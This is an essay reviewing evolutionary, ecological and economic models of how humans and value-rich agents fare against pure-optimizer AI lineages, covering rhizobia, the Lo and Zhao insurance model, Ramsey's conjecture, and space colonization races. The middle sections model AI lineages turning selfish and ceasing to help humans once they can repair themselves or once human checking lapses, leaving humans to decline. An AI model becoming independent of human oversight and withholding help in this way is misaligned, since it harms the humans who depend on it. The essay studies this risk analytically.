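Peas, beans and clover house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon. Converting nitrogen takes energy the bacteria could otherwise use to reproduce. One plant usually hosts several strains.

Suppose a strain of bacteria uses 10 units of energy to supply a plant with nitrogen, and the extra plant growth returns 30 units to the bacteria. If the strain has the plant to itself, it gains 20 units. If it shares the plant equally with nine strains that supply none, each strain gets 3 units, so the helper loses 7 while the others gain 3 each.

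*An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* (Denison and Muller, 2022) describes a model with the same pattern. Strains that invested more in helping the plant did better when each plant had only one strain, but with a realistic number of strains per plant, those that supplied no nitrogen beat those that supplied any.

*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* gives a more hopeful result. In its model, the partnership between plants and the fungi on their roots can stay stable without any punishment for cheating. But that stability relies on one-to-one feedback, in which a change that harms one partner also harms the other, as with the plant that has a single strain.

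Plants that host many strains of rhizobia protect themselves by cutting supplies to nodules that fix little nitrogen. Denison and Muller describe a soybean experiment in which this reduced the reproduction of rhizobia that fixed nitrogen at up to a third of the normal rate, but mostly spared those that fixed it at half the normal rate.

Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, found that peas compare nodules across their whole root system. A poor strain's nodules stayed small even when the better strain grew in a separate pot on the other half of the roots. But when the poor strain occupied most of a plant's nodules, those nodules grew almost as large as the better strain's. A plant that starved most of its nodules would risk running short of nitrogen.

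Humans who depended on mostly unhelpful machines might face the same difficulty. To reward help, they would have to give helpful machines something, withhold it from the others, and be able to withstand the consequences of withholding it.

### Helping as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how such discrimination could make even a pure optimizer helpful. In its model, AI systems belong to lineages, which are families of copies that inherit the same behavior. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either puts all its resources into replication or spends a fraction *c* of them on a service to humans.

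In each cycle, there is a probability *p* that a shock, such as a flaw in shared software, disables every copy in a lineage at once. Humans then restore each helpful copy with probability *s*_T and each selfish copy with probability 1 − *s*_T. If *s*_T is one half, they restore both kinds equally often, and natural selection favors lineages that give no help. Helpful lineages might still make humanity larger and better at repairs, but selfish lineages would benefit just as much.

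When humans can tell the two apart, helping works as insurance. In the simplest case, humans restore only helpful copies (*s*_T = 1), give no rewards in normal times, and are the only source of repairs. If a fraction *f* of a lineage's copies help, its size changes each cycle by a factor of

*m*(1 − *cf*) in a normal cycle

*hf* in a cycle with a shock

Here *m* is the number of copies that each selfish copy leaves in a normal cycle, and *h* is the number that humans restore for each helpful copy after a shock. Because these factors multiply from cycle to cycle, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

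*p* log(*hf*) + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

A small increase in *f* raises this average at a rate of *p*/*f* through better recovery and lowers it at a rate of (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*) through slower growth. The two rates are equal when

*f* = *p*/*c*

If *p* is greater than *c*, every copy helps. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, selection favors a lineage in which 20% of copies help. After 50 cycles with one shock, that lineage is about 13 times as large as one in which every copy helps and about four times as large as one in which 2% help. A lineage with no helpers dies out in the shock.

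The split helps the lineage because all copies face the same risk. In the companion paper *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give a simpler example. The environment rewards one action in 80% of generations and another in 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. A single copy does best by always choosing the action that is rewarded more often, but a lineage whose copies all did so would die out the first time the other action was rewarded. The lineage grows fastest with an 80–20 split, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. Less extreme penalties can change the best split.

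In Lo and Zhao's case, a fifth of the copies each spend a tenth of their resources on humans, so the lineage spends 2% in all. It can do this without caring about humans, and it remains a pure optimizer because the spending maximizes its long-run growth.

### When optimizers can repair themselves

A lineage that can repair itself has less reason to keep helpful copies as insurance. Let *k* be the lineage's own repair capacity as a fraction of what humans supply. If humans still target their repairs perfectly, the best share of helpful copies falls to *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*k*. With the same *p* and *c*, that share reaches zero once *k* is about 20%, so humans could be five times as good at repairs as the machines and still receive no help from them.

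Mistakes by humans have a similar effect, because selfish copies then get some repairs free. Lo and Zhao's general formula, without rewards in normal times, is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*_T + *k*) / (2*s*_T − 1)

With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, it gives these shares of helpful copies:

| Accuracy of human targeting (*s*_T) | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.05 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
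| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | none |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | none | none |
| 85% | none | none | none | none |

The formula assumes that copies choose independently, so that some help while others replicate. With perfect targeting, a lineage whose copies all had to make the same choice in each cycle would help in every cycle if *k* were below about 0.6%, and never help if *k* were higher. Agents that can plan might avoid this all-or-nothing result by assigning a fifth of their copies to help.

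Lineages can also invest in better self-repair. A lineage that spends 1% of its resources on humans can keep 10% of its copies helpful, and humans will restore those copies after a shock. If spending the same 1% on backup systems would restore more copies, selection eliminates helping. The lineage still spends 2% of its resources on insurance, but all of it goes to its own systems.

Dependence, like a niche, protects whoever can fill the role with the fewest resources. Suppose the machines' repair capacity is 17% of what humans supply, and humans then shift a fifth of their capacity to art and friendship. The ratio rises to about 21%, and the machines stop helping. Lo and Zhao do not model rival suppliers, but an optimizer that offered repairs using fewer resources could presumably replace the humans.

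Microbes also become less cooperative when they can get what they need elsewhere. Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature*, studied two yeast strains that each supply an amino acid the other needs. The relationship ranged from complete mutual dependence to competition in which one strain excluded the other, depending on how much of these amino acids was freely available.

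Mutual dependence can also break down under stress, as it did in the bacterial experiment of *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*. When partnership holds back adaptation, becoming independent may be the best way to survive. *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (2025) adds that plants and fungi could abandon a mutualism even if punishment had removed every advantage of cheating.

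### When repairs are scarce or nobody checks

A growing AI population can become less dependent on humans without any new technology. Suppose humans can do only a fixed amount of repair work after each shock. If the number of AI copies doubles, each copy gets half as much human help but can still repair itself as well as before. A lineage with *k* = 1% would reach the 20% limit after the AI population had grown about twentyfold.

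Lo and Zhao call this dilution. Dilution permanently ends helping if the AI population can keep growing without human repairs. Otherwise, shocks can shrink the population until human help matters again. Some repairs, such as software patches, are not diluted because one patch can serve any number of copies.

Humans may also stop distinguishing between helpful and selfish machines. Checking takes effort, but people who never check can still benefit from helpful machines. If the benefits are equally available to everyone, selection among humans eliminates the checkers. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and no self-repair, more than 71% of humans would have to restore only helpful machines to sustain any helping if the rest restored machines at random.

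Checkers can survive if they receive enough of the benefit privately, for instance through services open only to them. They must also be numerous at the start, because a few checkers cannot make helping worthwhile for the machines. This is positive frequency dependence, so checking tends to spread to everyone or disappear.

Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait. People can also learn it, pay specialists to do it or require it by law, so real societies might escape this trap or fall into it much faster than inheritance would allow.

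A field experiment on clover shows that the helpers in a partnership can decline in both number and quality. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, compared soil that had received nitrogen fertilizer for 33 years with soil that had not. Clover's preferred bacterial partner was about a third as common in the fertilized soil. The researchers also grew clover with bacteria from each soil. A gene variant associated with poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the nodules of plants given bacteria from the fertilized soil. The declines in number and quality each accounted for about half of the benefit the plants lost.

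### How much help would humans need?

Selection can favor some helping but too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that selfish activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If the AI population can outgrow humans without human repairs, human survival depends on whether the helpful share exceeds a threshold.

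When AI's influence can grow without limit, the share of copies that must help is the harm done by a selfish copy divided by the sum of that harm and the good done by a helpful copy. If the harm and the good are equal, half of all copies must help. If only 20% help, each helpful copy must do more than four times as much good as a selfish copy does harm.

This also makes the limit on self-repair stricter. Suppose humans need 10% of copies to help. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and perfect targeting, *k* must stay below about 10% for humans to survive, although helping doesn't disappear until *k* reaches 20%. When *k* is between these limits, humans get some help but still die out.

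Complete dependence protects humans in a different way. In one simulation, AI lineages could not repair themselves, and 20% of copies helped, less than the 32% humans needed. Humans declined as AI spread, but this left fewer people to make repairs, so each shock destroyed more of the AI population. Humans then recovered, and the cycle began again. Lo and Zhao prove that humans cannot dwindle to nothing under these conditions. However, their equations allow a population to recover from a tiny fraction of its size, whereas a few surviving humans might die out by chance.

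Lo and Zhao also simulated a race between human growth and AI growth. The machines could partly repair themselves, and humans' repair capacity grew with their numbers. As the human population grew, the machines therefore helped more, which led to further human growth. The helpful share started below the required 32%. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the AI population's growth, and the share passed 32% by the fourth generation. In another run, with only one early shock, AI spread quickly, the human population began to fall, and the machines stopped helping.

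The two runs had the same starting conditions and differed only in when shocks happened. Humans won the race within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 random shock sequences. That figure depends on the chosen settings, which included a 10% chance of a shock in each cycle and 98% accurate targeting.

Other settings can be much less favorable. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of shock frequency, burden of helping, human accuracy and required help from ranges they considered illustrative. Even with no self-repair, selection favored enough helping in only 2.4% of them. Widening or shifting any one of the four ranges in humans' favor raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing all four raised it to 99.7%. These percentages are not real-world probabilities. Nobody has the record of shared failures needed to estimate *p* in the real world.

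Rewards in normal times would help considerably. If humans gave a bonus worth 20% of a selfish copy's normal output to the copies they chose to reward, the 2.4% would rise to 36.4%. With perfect targeting and *c* = 0.10, a bonus of 10% would make up for what a copy loses by helping, so selection would favor lineages in which every copy helped. However, the model leaves out the expense of these bonuses to humans, which could become large as the AI population grows.

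The prediction that humans may die out also depends heavily on the harm from selfish AI, which Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive from an account of production, trade or competition for land and energy. If selfish machines did humans no harm, humans could survive in the model without help, though their share of the world's resources could still shrink.

Helpfulness may also take a long time to fall to the levels the formulas predict under selection. In simulations that began with lineages humans had selected for helpfulness, at least 87% of behavior was still helpful on average over the first human generation, which spanned 50 AI cycles. The long-run levels were between 20% and 48%, and typical lineage populations took 12 to 45 human generations to approach them. People could therefore mistake a slow decline for a stable partnership, as an observer of the sagebrush plants might have done.

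### A model that assumes mutual benefit

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, builds mutual benefit into the equations. Humans and AI each support the other's development, while conflict harms the partnership and governance restrains it. In this model, stronger governance makes a stable balance easier to guarantee. But the model has no competing AI lineages, so it cannot show whether a selfish lineage would displace the helpful ones.

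Chakraborty's simulations covered a grid of starting points with different levels of AI development and governance strength. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a partnership that brought little benefit. Coexistence was most likely when AI started at a low or moderate level of development. The 52.5% is close to Lo and Zhao's 52% only by coincidence, since their figure counts random sequences of shocks rather than starting points.

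Governance made a large difference. The standard simulation scored 0.991 on an index that is high when humans, AI and governance all do well and conflict is low. Without governance, AI came to dominate and the score fell to 0.320. Excessive governance prevented this but also held back useful AI development, and the score was 0.352. Chakraborty did not estimate the settings from real societies, so the scores show only how the equations behave.

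The result without governance is discouraging for coexistence, but governance in this model need not come from a central enforcer. Chakraborty recommends dividing oversight among developers, the organizations that use AI, regulators and the public.

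## Can value-rich agents keep their share by saving?

Value-rich agents that own enough property do not have to be useful to anyone. If nobody can take what they own, they lose it only by spending it, so they might keep up with optimizers by spending less. Economists have asked for almost a century what happens in an economy with secure property when some people are more willing to save than others.

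### The most patient household

The mathematician Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) review how later economists developed this idea and prove a strong version of it.

The argument starts from impatience, which economists measure as the yearly return at which a household neither adds to its wealth nor draws it down. A household with an impatience rate of 4% saves while investments return more than that, and eventually runs down its wealth if they return less. Suppose its neighbor has a rate of 2%. Both save while returns are high, but each new machine adds less to output than the one before, so returns fall as capital accumulates. Once returns stay below 4%, the first household starts selling its machines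 while the neighbor keeps buying. By the time returns settle at 2%, the neighbor owns every machine.

In 1980 Robert Becker proved that if households cannot borrow, such an economy has exactly one steady state. In that state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else spends all their wages. Truman Bewley found that if impatient households can borrow against their future wages, they consume nothing after a finite time.

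Becker's proof left open whether an economy would ever reach his steady state. Mitra and Sorger showed that it always does if time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's original paper, but that there are exceptions if time moves in discrete steps. In those exceptions, every impatient household still runs out of capital repeatedly, but it may keep rebuilding some, and the most patient household may also repeatedly hit zero. Mitra and Sorger do not consider either treatment of time more realistic, so the conjecture is less secure than its simple logic makes it seem.

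The winning household in Becker's steady state has stopped accumulating and spends its entire income, including the interest. A value-rich household could therefore own everything and spend its time on music, provided that nobody else is more patient. But a pure optimizer would be more patient, because it wants growth for its own sake. It would keep saving at a return of 1% or 0.1%, and a value-rich household with an impatience rate of 2% would gradually sell its assets to the optimizer.

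Bouché and Pakhnin found an exception in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*. In their model, less patient households can hold some of the capital indefinitely if new households with no wealth keep arriving. This probably would not help value-rich agents against software optimizers, because an optimizer that copied itself would have good reason to give the copies capital.

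### When labor stops paying

Becker's impatient households lose their capital but keep their wages. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that advanced AI would remove this protection. Machines have so far needed workers, and a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. Accumulating capital has therefore lowered its return and raised wages, which has limited the inequality that saving creates. If machines could do everything workers do, an extra machine would stay useful however many there were. Nearly everything would then go to whoever was wealthiest when this change happened, and within that group to those who saved the most.

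Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The coefficient is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person receives everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving would widen the gap further, as would the higher returns that large investors can earn on deals closed to small ones.

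Patience does not help people who have nothing to save. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and if their labor became worthless, they could not start saving.

Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labor's share of income vanishes only under extreme assumptions. Either machines must replace workers perfectly in every task, or capital must grow without limit while wages stay positive. The second requires the return on capital to stay forever above depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. Pure optimizers would demand almost nothing for waiting, whereas human savers demand a good deal, so optimizers would make this condition easier to meet.

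Impatient households could keep growing richer if returns stayed above their impatience rate forever. They would then be outcompeted only in Bostrom's second sense, by losing their share of total wealth.

### Patience minus error

A patient agent can still lose its fortune through bad bets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that a trader's survival depends only on patience and beliefs when markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on, or insure against, every possible event.

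The simplest version comes from *The Market Organism* (2006), a conference paper by the same two economists. In each period, one of several states occurs, such as heads or tails, with fixed probabilities. For every state, traders can buy a security that pays one unit if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Each trader has a discount factor β, the weight she gives to enjoyment next period relative to enjoyment now. In the paper's main example, she spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each period and divides the rest among the securities according to how likely she thinks each state is. Wealth then moves from traders with inaccurate beliefs to traders with accurate ones.

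Her prospects depend on a single number:

survival index = ln β − belief error

The belief error is the relative entropy between the truth and her beliefs. This is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all states, where *p* is a state's true probability and *q* is the probability she assigns to it. It is zero when she is exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning her consumption shrinks towards zero.

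Suppose a value-rich agent has a discount factor of 0.96 and accurate beliefs, and its more patient rival has a discount factor of 0.98. The agent spends 4% of its wealth each period and the rival 2%. The rival's advantage is ln(0.98/0.96), or about 0.021, so it still loses if its belief error is larger than that. If both bet on a fair coin every period, the outcome depends on how often the rival expects heads:

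| Rival's estimate of heads | Rival's belief error | Who vanishes | Periods for the loser's relative wealth to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | value-rich agent | 34 |
| 55% | 0.005 | value-rich agent | 44 |
| 60% | 0.020 | value-rich agent | 3,300 |
| 65% | 0.047 | rival | 26 |

The halving times are averages, because luck moves both fortunes up and down. Against an optimizer that spent almost nothing, the same value-rich agent would survive only if the optimizer estimated the chance of heads at above 64% or below 36%.

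Few competent agents would keep making such a mistake about a coin they watched every period. Blume and Easley found that traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and who consider the true probabilities possible from the start, all end up with accurate beliefs. Among these traders, those who start with fewer possibilities in mind learn faster. Once everyone has learned, only the difference in patience remains. Value-rich agents might keep an advantage if the world changed constantly and they understood it better, but loving music doesn't make an agent a better forecaster, and an optimizer could hire the same experts.

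An agent that matches the best trader in both patience and beliefs is safe, because its consumption stays within fixed multiples of that trader's forever. Matching only the index is riskier. With more than three possible states, a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the survivors' beliefs vanishes despite having an equally high index, because whatever happens, some other trader has bet on it more heavily.

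The theorem also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, and it can fail if they grow too quickly. It therefore applies better to an economy that has stopped growing than to one whose growth is just starting to accelerate.

Real markets are far from complete. For example, nobody can buy insurance today against a war in the year 2400. In incomplete markets, attitudes to risk also affect survival, and the trader with the best beliefs may lose. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an overoptimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate the market. Value-rich agents could benefit from such optimism, but they could not overtake a pure optimizer by saving alone, because it already saves everything.

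Incomplete markets may even be better for the people in them. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank market structures when traders disagree about the future, and compares complete markets with ones that have borrowing limits or transaction costs. A borrowing limit can stop mistaken traders from betting away everything they will ever earn, but someone has to impose it.

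### Save first, enjoy later

Value-rich agents could also become as patient as optimizers by postponing what they enjoy. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources now, whatever they plan to use them for. Whether someone hopes to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of himself, he should begin by surviving, growing and defending what he has. If both kinds of agent do this equally well, natural selection cannot favor either.

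On this view, selection favors patient agents, whatever they are patient for. The people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who today care what happens then. Wishes about one's own near future will gradually lose influence. The retired violinist who wants to hear a concert tonight is at a disadvantage compared with a violinist who wants concerts to exist in a million years, because the second violinist can wait.

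Evolution has not worked this way so far, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, so those with an immediate urge to eat, mate and defend territory multiply. Parents also cannot choose their children's values. People can extend their influence only through "very lossy copies" of themselves, and a charitable foundation that hires new staff each generation drifts towards the values of the people available to hire. Machines that could plan over long periods and pass on their goals exactly would remove both obstacles.

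Christiano expected the outcome to be good because most people's wishes for the distant future are fairly generous. He also thought that altruists with only 1% of all resources might create most of the value in the world, by their own standards, because hardly anyone else would be trying to create it. If so, having a small share is less of a problem than it seems, as long as the share stops shrinking.

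One commenter doubted that humans could build a planner with stable values before competition changed those values, and thought that even if they could, it might be too inefficient to survive beside other designs. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future should be weak in the long run, unless it won some irreversible victory first. He put the chance that humanity would handle the transition between 50% and 90%.

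In 2019 Christiano named the underlying idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, is influence that its owner can later use for almost any purpose. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments and did not claim that it is always true.

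### When does "later" come?

A value-rich agent that saves everything keeps pace with an optimizer, but like the optimizer, it spends nothing on the other things it values. Its share begins to shrink once it starts spending. If investments always return 5% a year, waiting another year always buys 5% more concerts. An agent that cares equally about every year therefore never has a reason to start spending, and it could become very rich without ever hearing a concert.

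An agent that postpones spending can eventually spend if growth ends. Suppose a value-rich agent and a pure optimizer each own a star that yields 100 units of energy a year beyond its upkeep, and neither can find an investment that would raise this output. The value-rich agent spends all 100 units on music. The optimizer would like to invest its 100 units but cannot. A year later each still owns one star. Secure ownership works like a private niche here. Neither agent limits the other, so their overlap in the niche model is zero, and the value-rich agent can spend its whole surplus without losing its share.

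This peace depends on the value-rich agent's refusal to sell. The optimizer can offer a century's worth of energy upfront for permanent ownership of the star, and an impatient owner might accept. The peace also depends on how much defense it takes to stop an attack. An optimizer with nothing productive to buy may put its 100 units into an army. If one unit of defense can stop four units of attack, the value-rich agent needs 25 units for defense and has 75 left for music. If defense has no such advantage, the whole surplus goes into defense and none is ever left for music.

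Saving is most promising when agents can foresee the end of the contest. In Shulman's version, the contest is a race to settle space, which ends when no reachable territory is left.

### Spending that cannot wait

Saving works only for things an agent can postpone. Carlsmith lists several ways agents with good values might be at a disadvantage even if they are willing to wait for their rewards.

A value-rich agent whose moral rules forbid lying, cheating or stealing cannot copy a rival whose success depends on doing so. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny. A value-rich agent would count these as losses in themselves, and it could not undo them later by spending the proceeds well. A rival might also gain an advantage by spending no time on whether its methods are wrong.

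Having vulnerable dependents is another disadvantage. An agent that cares about biological humans has to keep them fed, housed and safe throughout the contest, because it cannot let them die and bring them back afterward. Its enemies can also threaten them, whereas an optimizer has only itself to protect.

Some agents will also use more resources than others to keep their values stable. A value-rich agent that wants its descendants to love music has to check that they still do, while a rival that does not mind what its descendants value can put those resources into growth.

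Some values may also be easier to spread than others, so groups of agents can lose members to a rival movement even if no one takes their property by force.

Even a small cost has a large effect if it never stops. An agent that postpones every concert but spends 0.5% of its wealth a year on dependents and on checking its copies falls to half its rival's size in about 140 years. But the rival would probably have disadvantages too. An agent known to lie and steal has trouble finding partners, and one that does not supervise its descendants may end up competing with them. Carlsmith's list shows where strategy-stealing could fail, but the size of each disadvantage is unknown.

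### Bostrom's case against relying on the market

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that saving would be enough for value-rich agents to keep their share: theft, the loss of values over time, and the free-rider problem. A defender of free markets might say that these agents need no special protection, because people who value art and friendship will pay for them, and people who want more of them later will invest. In support of this view, Bostrom notes that nobody today sees a need to tax investment to encourage consumption.

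Bostrom worries about theft because no system of property rights is perfect. Powerful optimizers might seize others' property in a coup or through many small attacks, or they might influence governments to pass laws in their favor. Value-rich agents could steal too, but he expects the more productive side to gain more than it loses. Imperfect enforcement would then steadily move wealth to the optimizers.

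The free-rider problem arises because the survival of value-rich life may be a public good, something everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a million people would each gain 10 units from knowing that music will still exist in the far future. A fund could guarantee this if each person contributed 1 unit, and each contribution raises the chance of success by one in a million. A contribution is then worth 10 units to the group but only 0.00001 units to the person who makes it, so each person does better by keeping the money even though everyone would be better off if they all contributed.

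Agents are tempted to leave saving to others only if they want value-rich life to exist regardless of who lives it. An agent that wants to be around to hear music in a thousand years can save for itself. But Christiano's argument relies heavily on people who care about the distant future as a whole, and they face this temptation most.

### Can values survive the wait?

Saving does not help value-rich agents if whoever eventually spends the money has different values. Bostrom points out that a population stays value-rich only if its members live indefinitely and never change their values, if they reproduce in ways that pass on their values almost perfectly, or if at least as many agents convert to value-rich life as leave it.

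Even rare value drift can eventually shift much of a family's wealth to pure optimizers. Suppose one copy in a million turns into a pure optimizer and takes a millionth of its family's wealth. If the rest of the family spends 1% of its wealth a year on its values, the optimizer's descendants will own as much as all the others combined after about 1,400 years. If the family is still postponing that spending, the optimizer's wealth grows no faster than the others' and its share stays at a millionth. Saving therefore also limits the damage from value drift until the spending begins.

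Shulman argues that digital agents could make accidental changes extremely rare by storing several copies of their data and comparing them. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion. Taking the majority reading will therefore almost always recover the original. Bostrom agrees that such checks could reduce copying errors to negligible levels. Engineers could also encrypt the control system of a self-copying machine so that any random change would almost certainly destroy it.

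But such checks only detect differences between a copy and its original, so they miss changes in the original itself when it learns something. Bostrom suggests that an agent could change by acquiring a new mental ability, combining modules taken from different minds, growing up, or encountering a persuasive idea. Each step might be deliberate and free of errors and still produce an agent that no longer cares about music. Carlsmith describes the danger that agents come to value for their own sake things they once wanted only as means, which is particularly relevant here because an agent that has saved for 10,000 years might end up caring only about saving.

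A society could forbid learning and experiment to keep its values stable, but Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself. Such a society would also compete poorly. Even perfectly stable values wouldn't help if the population included optimizers from the start, because the optimizers' values would be stable too.

Bostrom's most practical suggestion is a "safety pact". Before changing itself, an agent gives trusted others the power to reverse the change if they judge that its earlier self would have disapproved. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as the overseer. This addresses learning directly, because the overseer judges the agent's values and does not just compare data. But keeping the overseer running takes additional resources, which a careless rival can use for something else. An agent could also drift a long way through small changes that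 each seem harmless to the latest overseer. Comparing every new version with the first would prevent this, but only as long as the first version could still understand its successors.

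## Who wins a race for unclaimed territory?

Secure property rights let a value-rich agent save now and spend later, but they protect only what someone already owns, and almost nothing beyond Earth has an owner. If value-rich agents and pure optimizers both set out to settle other stars, whoever reaches a star first may keep it for billions of years. A small difference in speed could then determine how much each side ever has.

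### Selection at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such a race. Colonists send out "seeds", self-contained craft that land at an "oasis", such as a star, and use its resources to grow into a colony that launches more seeds. The first seed to land owns the oasis, because Hanson saw no good way to enforce claims to empty stars against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

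The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

*G* = *R* / (*CA*)

*R* is the amount of resources the colony has gathered for launching seeds, *C* is the amount each seed uses, and *A* is the number of seeds launched for each one that survives the trip. Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, so *G*, the average number of survivors, is 10. A colony with that many survivors to spare could launch sooner with fewer seeds, or send them faster and farther at greater risk. Its descendants would then overtake more cautious colonies at the front. This continues until *G* falls to 1.

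Colonies at the front would also put great effort into toughening their seeds. Suppose a plain seed has one chance in a trillion of surviving a trip, and the danger is the same all along the way. A tougher seed that typically gets twice as far before being destroyed would have one chance in a million of surviving the same trip, so a colony would use up to a million times as many resources to make one.

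A lineage that spends on its values can't last at this front. If it spent 1% of *R* on music, it would have a *G* of 0.99 and halve in number about every 69 generations, unless it slowed down and fell behind. Colonists at the front would wait any length of time for investments whose returns keep up with it, but they discount returns that arrive behind it.

Colonists who fall behind find fewer and poorer empty oases. In Hanson's model they inherit their ancestors' preferences, so they use what is left to try to catch up. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. His main caveat is that slower waves of colonists with other preferences might follow. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much space in the same time.

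### Who keeps the land behind the front?

A decade later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) described a livelier interior. A lineage at the front can occasionally leave a few settlers behind and still stay competitive for a long time, because this takes only a tiny fraction of its resources. Selection works only weakly against the habit. The settlers then develop their oasis, spread to deserted ones nearby and repel later arrivals.

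The interior therefore goes to whichever front lineages left settlers. Suppose value-rich lineages make up 1% of the front and leave settlers at half their oases, while optimizers make up 99% and leave settlers at one oasis in a thousand. If each group of settlers spreads equally well, value-rich agents end up with about 83% of the interior. But an optimizer that wants lasting power as well as speed would leave settlers too. If both kinds did so equally often, the value-rich share of the interior would be only 1%.

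Hanson assumed, among other things, many generations of colonists, little coordination among them and technology that has stopped improving. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

### Travel first, enjoy later

In a 2012 reply to the wildfire picture, Shulman argues that value-rich colonists can travel as fast as the optimizers until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

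Their probes must carry instructions to do this, which is the plan's only handicap. Any probe that can build a civilization from raw materials already needs an artificial intelligence, star charts and a vast technical library. Shulman guessed that instructions for later use might add a billionth to this data. The data might be a thousandth or less of the probe's mass, most of which is propulsion, construction equipment and shielding against impacts. The slowdown might then be about one part in a trillion. The instructions could be even shorter if they only told the probe to obey orders sent later.

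Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) allows 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload, so carrying a little extra data would hardly change the probe's total mass.

The handicap also has limited time to add up. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, galaxies beyond a certain distance are already out of reach forever, so the race ends after some billions of light-years. Without that limit, even a handicap of a trillionth would eventually let the faster side surround the slower one.

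In the comments on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that this could work for agents who controlled a large part of the initial frontier. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis for other purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He wrote that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". A commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

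### How small must the handicap be?

Even a small speed penalty can decide who reaches distant territory first. Suppose two sides start 10 light-years apart, leave at the same time and travel in straight lines at nearly the speed of light through a region that extends 10 billion light-years in every direction. A target can be at most 10 light-years closer to the slower side than to its rival. If the slower side's speed penalty is one in a thousand, it loses that advantage after 10,000 light-years, and the rival reaches every target beyond that distance first.

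| Speed penalty | Distance behind after 10 billion light-years | Slower side's share of the territory |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 million light-years | almost none (a sphere 10,000 light-years across) |
| One in a million | 10,000 light-years | almost none (a sphere 10 million light-years across) |
| One in a billion | 10 light-years | 12.5% |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.96% |

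With Shulman's figure, value-rich colonists arrive about four days late after 10 billion years and lose almost nothing. Differences in star spacing or chance encounters with dust would matter far more. With a penalty of one in a thousand, they arrive 10 million years late and are confined to a small part of one galaxy. If they had no rival, the same penalty would shrink the volume they could reach by only 0.3%.

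His conclusion therefore holds even if the handicap is a hundred times his estimate, but not if it is a million times his estimate. Instructions alone are unlikely to weigh that much. A larger handicap could come from the other disadvantages on Carlsmith's list, such as extra equipment to check that a probe's values have not drifted.

Leaving late could do more damage than traveling slowly. If the value-rich side in this example left five years after its rival, its share would fall from a half to a quarter. After a ten-year delay it would get nothing, because the rival's probes would already have reached its home. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the concern that a rush to launch would put agents who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. Without a rival, an agent would lose very little by reflecting first. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that each year of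 delay would lose roughly one galaxy to cosmic expansion, out of at least a billion within reach.

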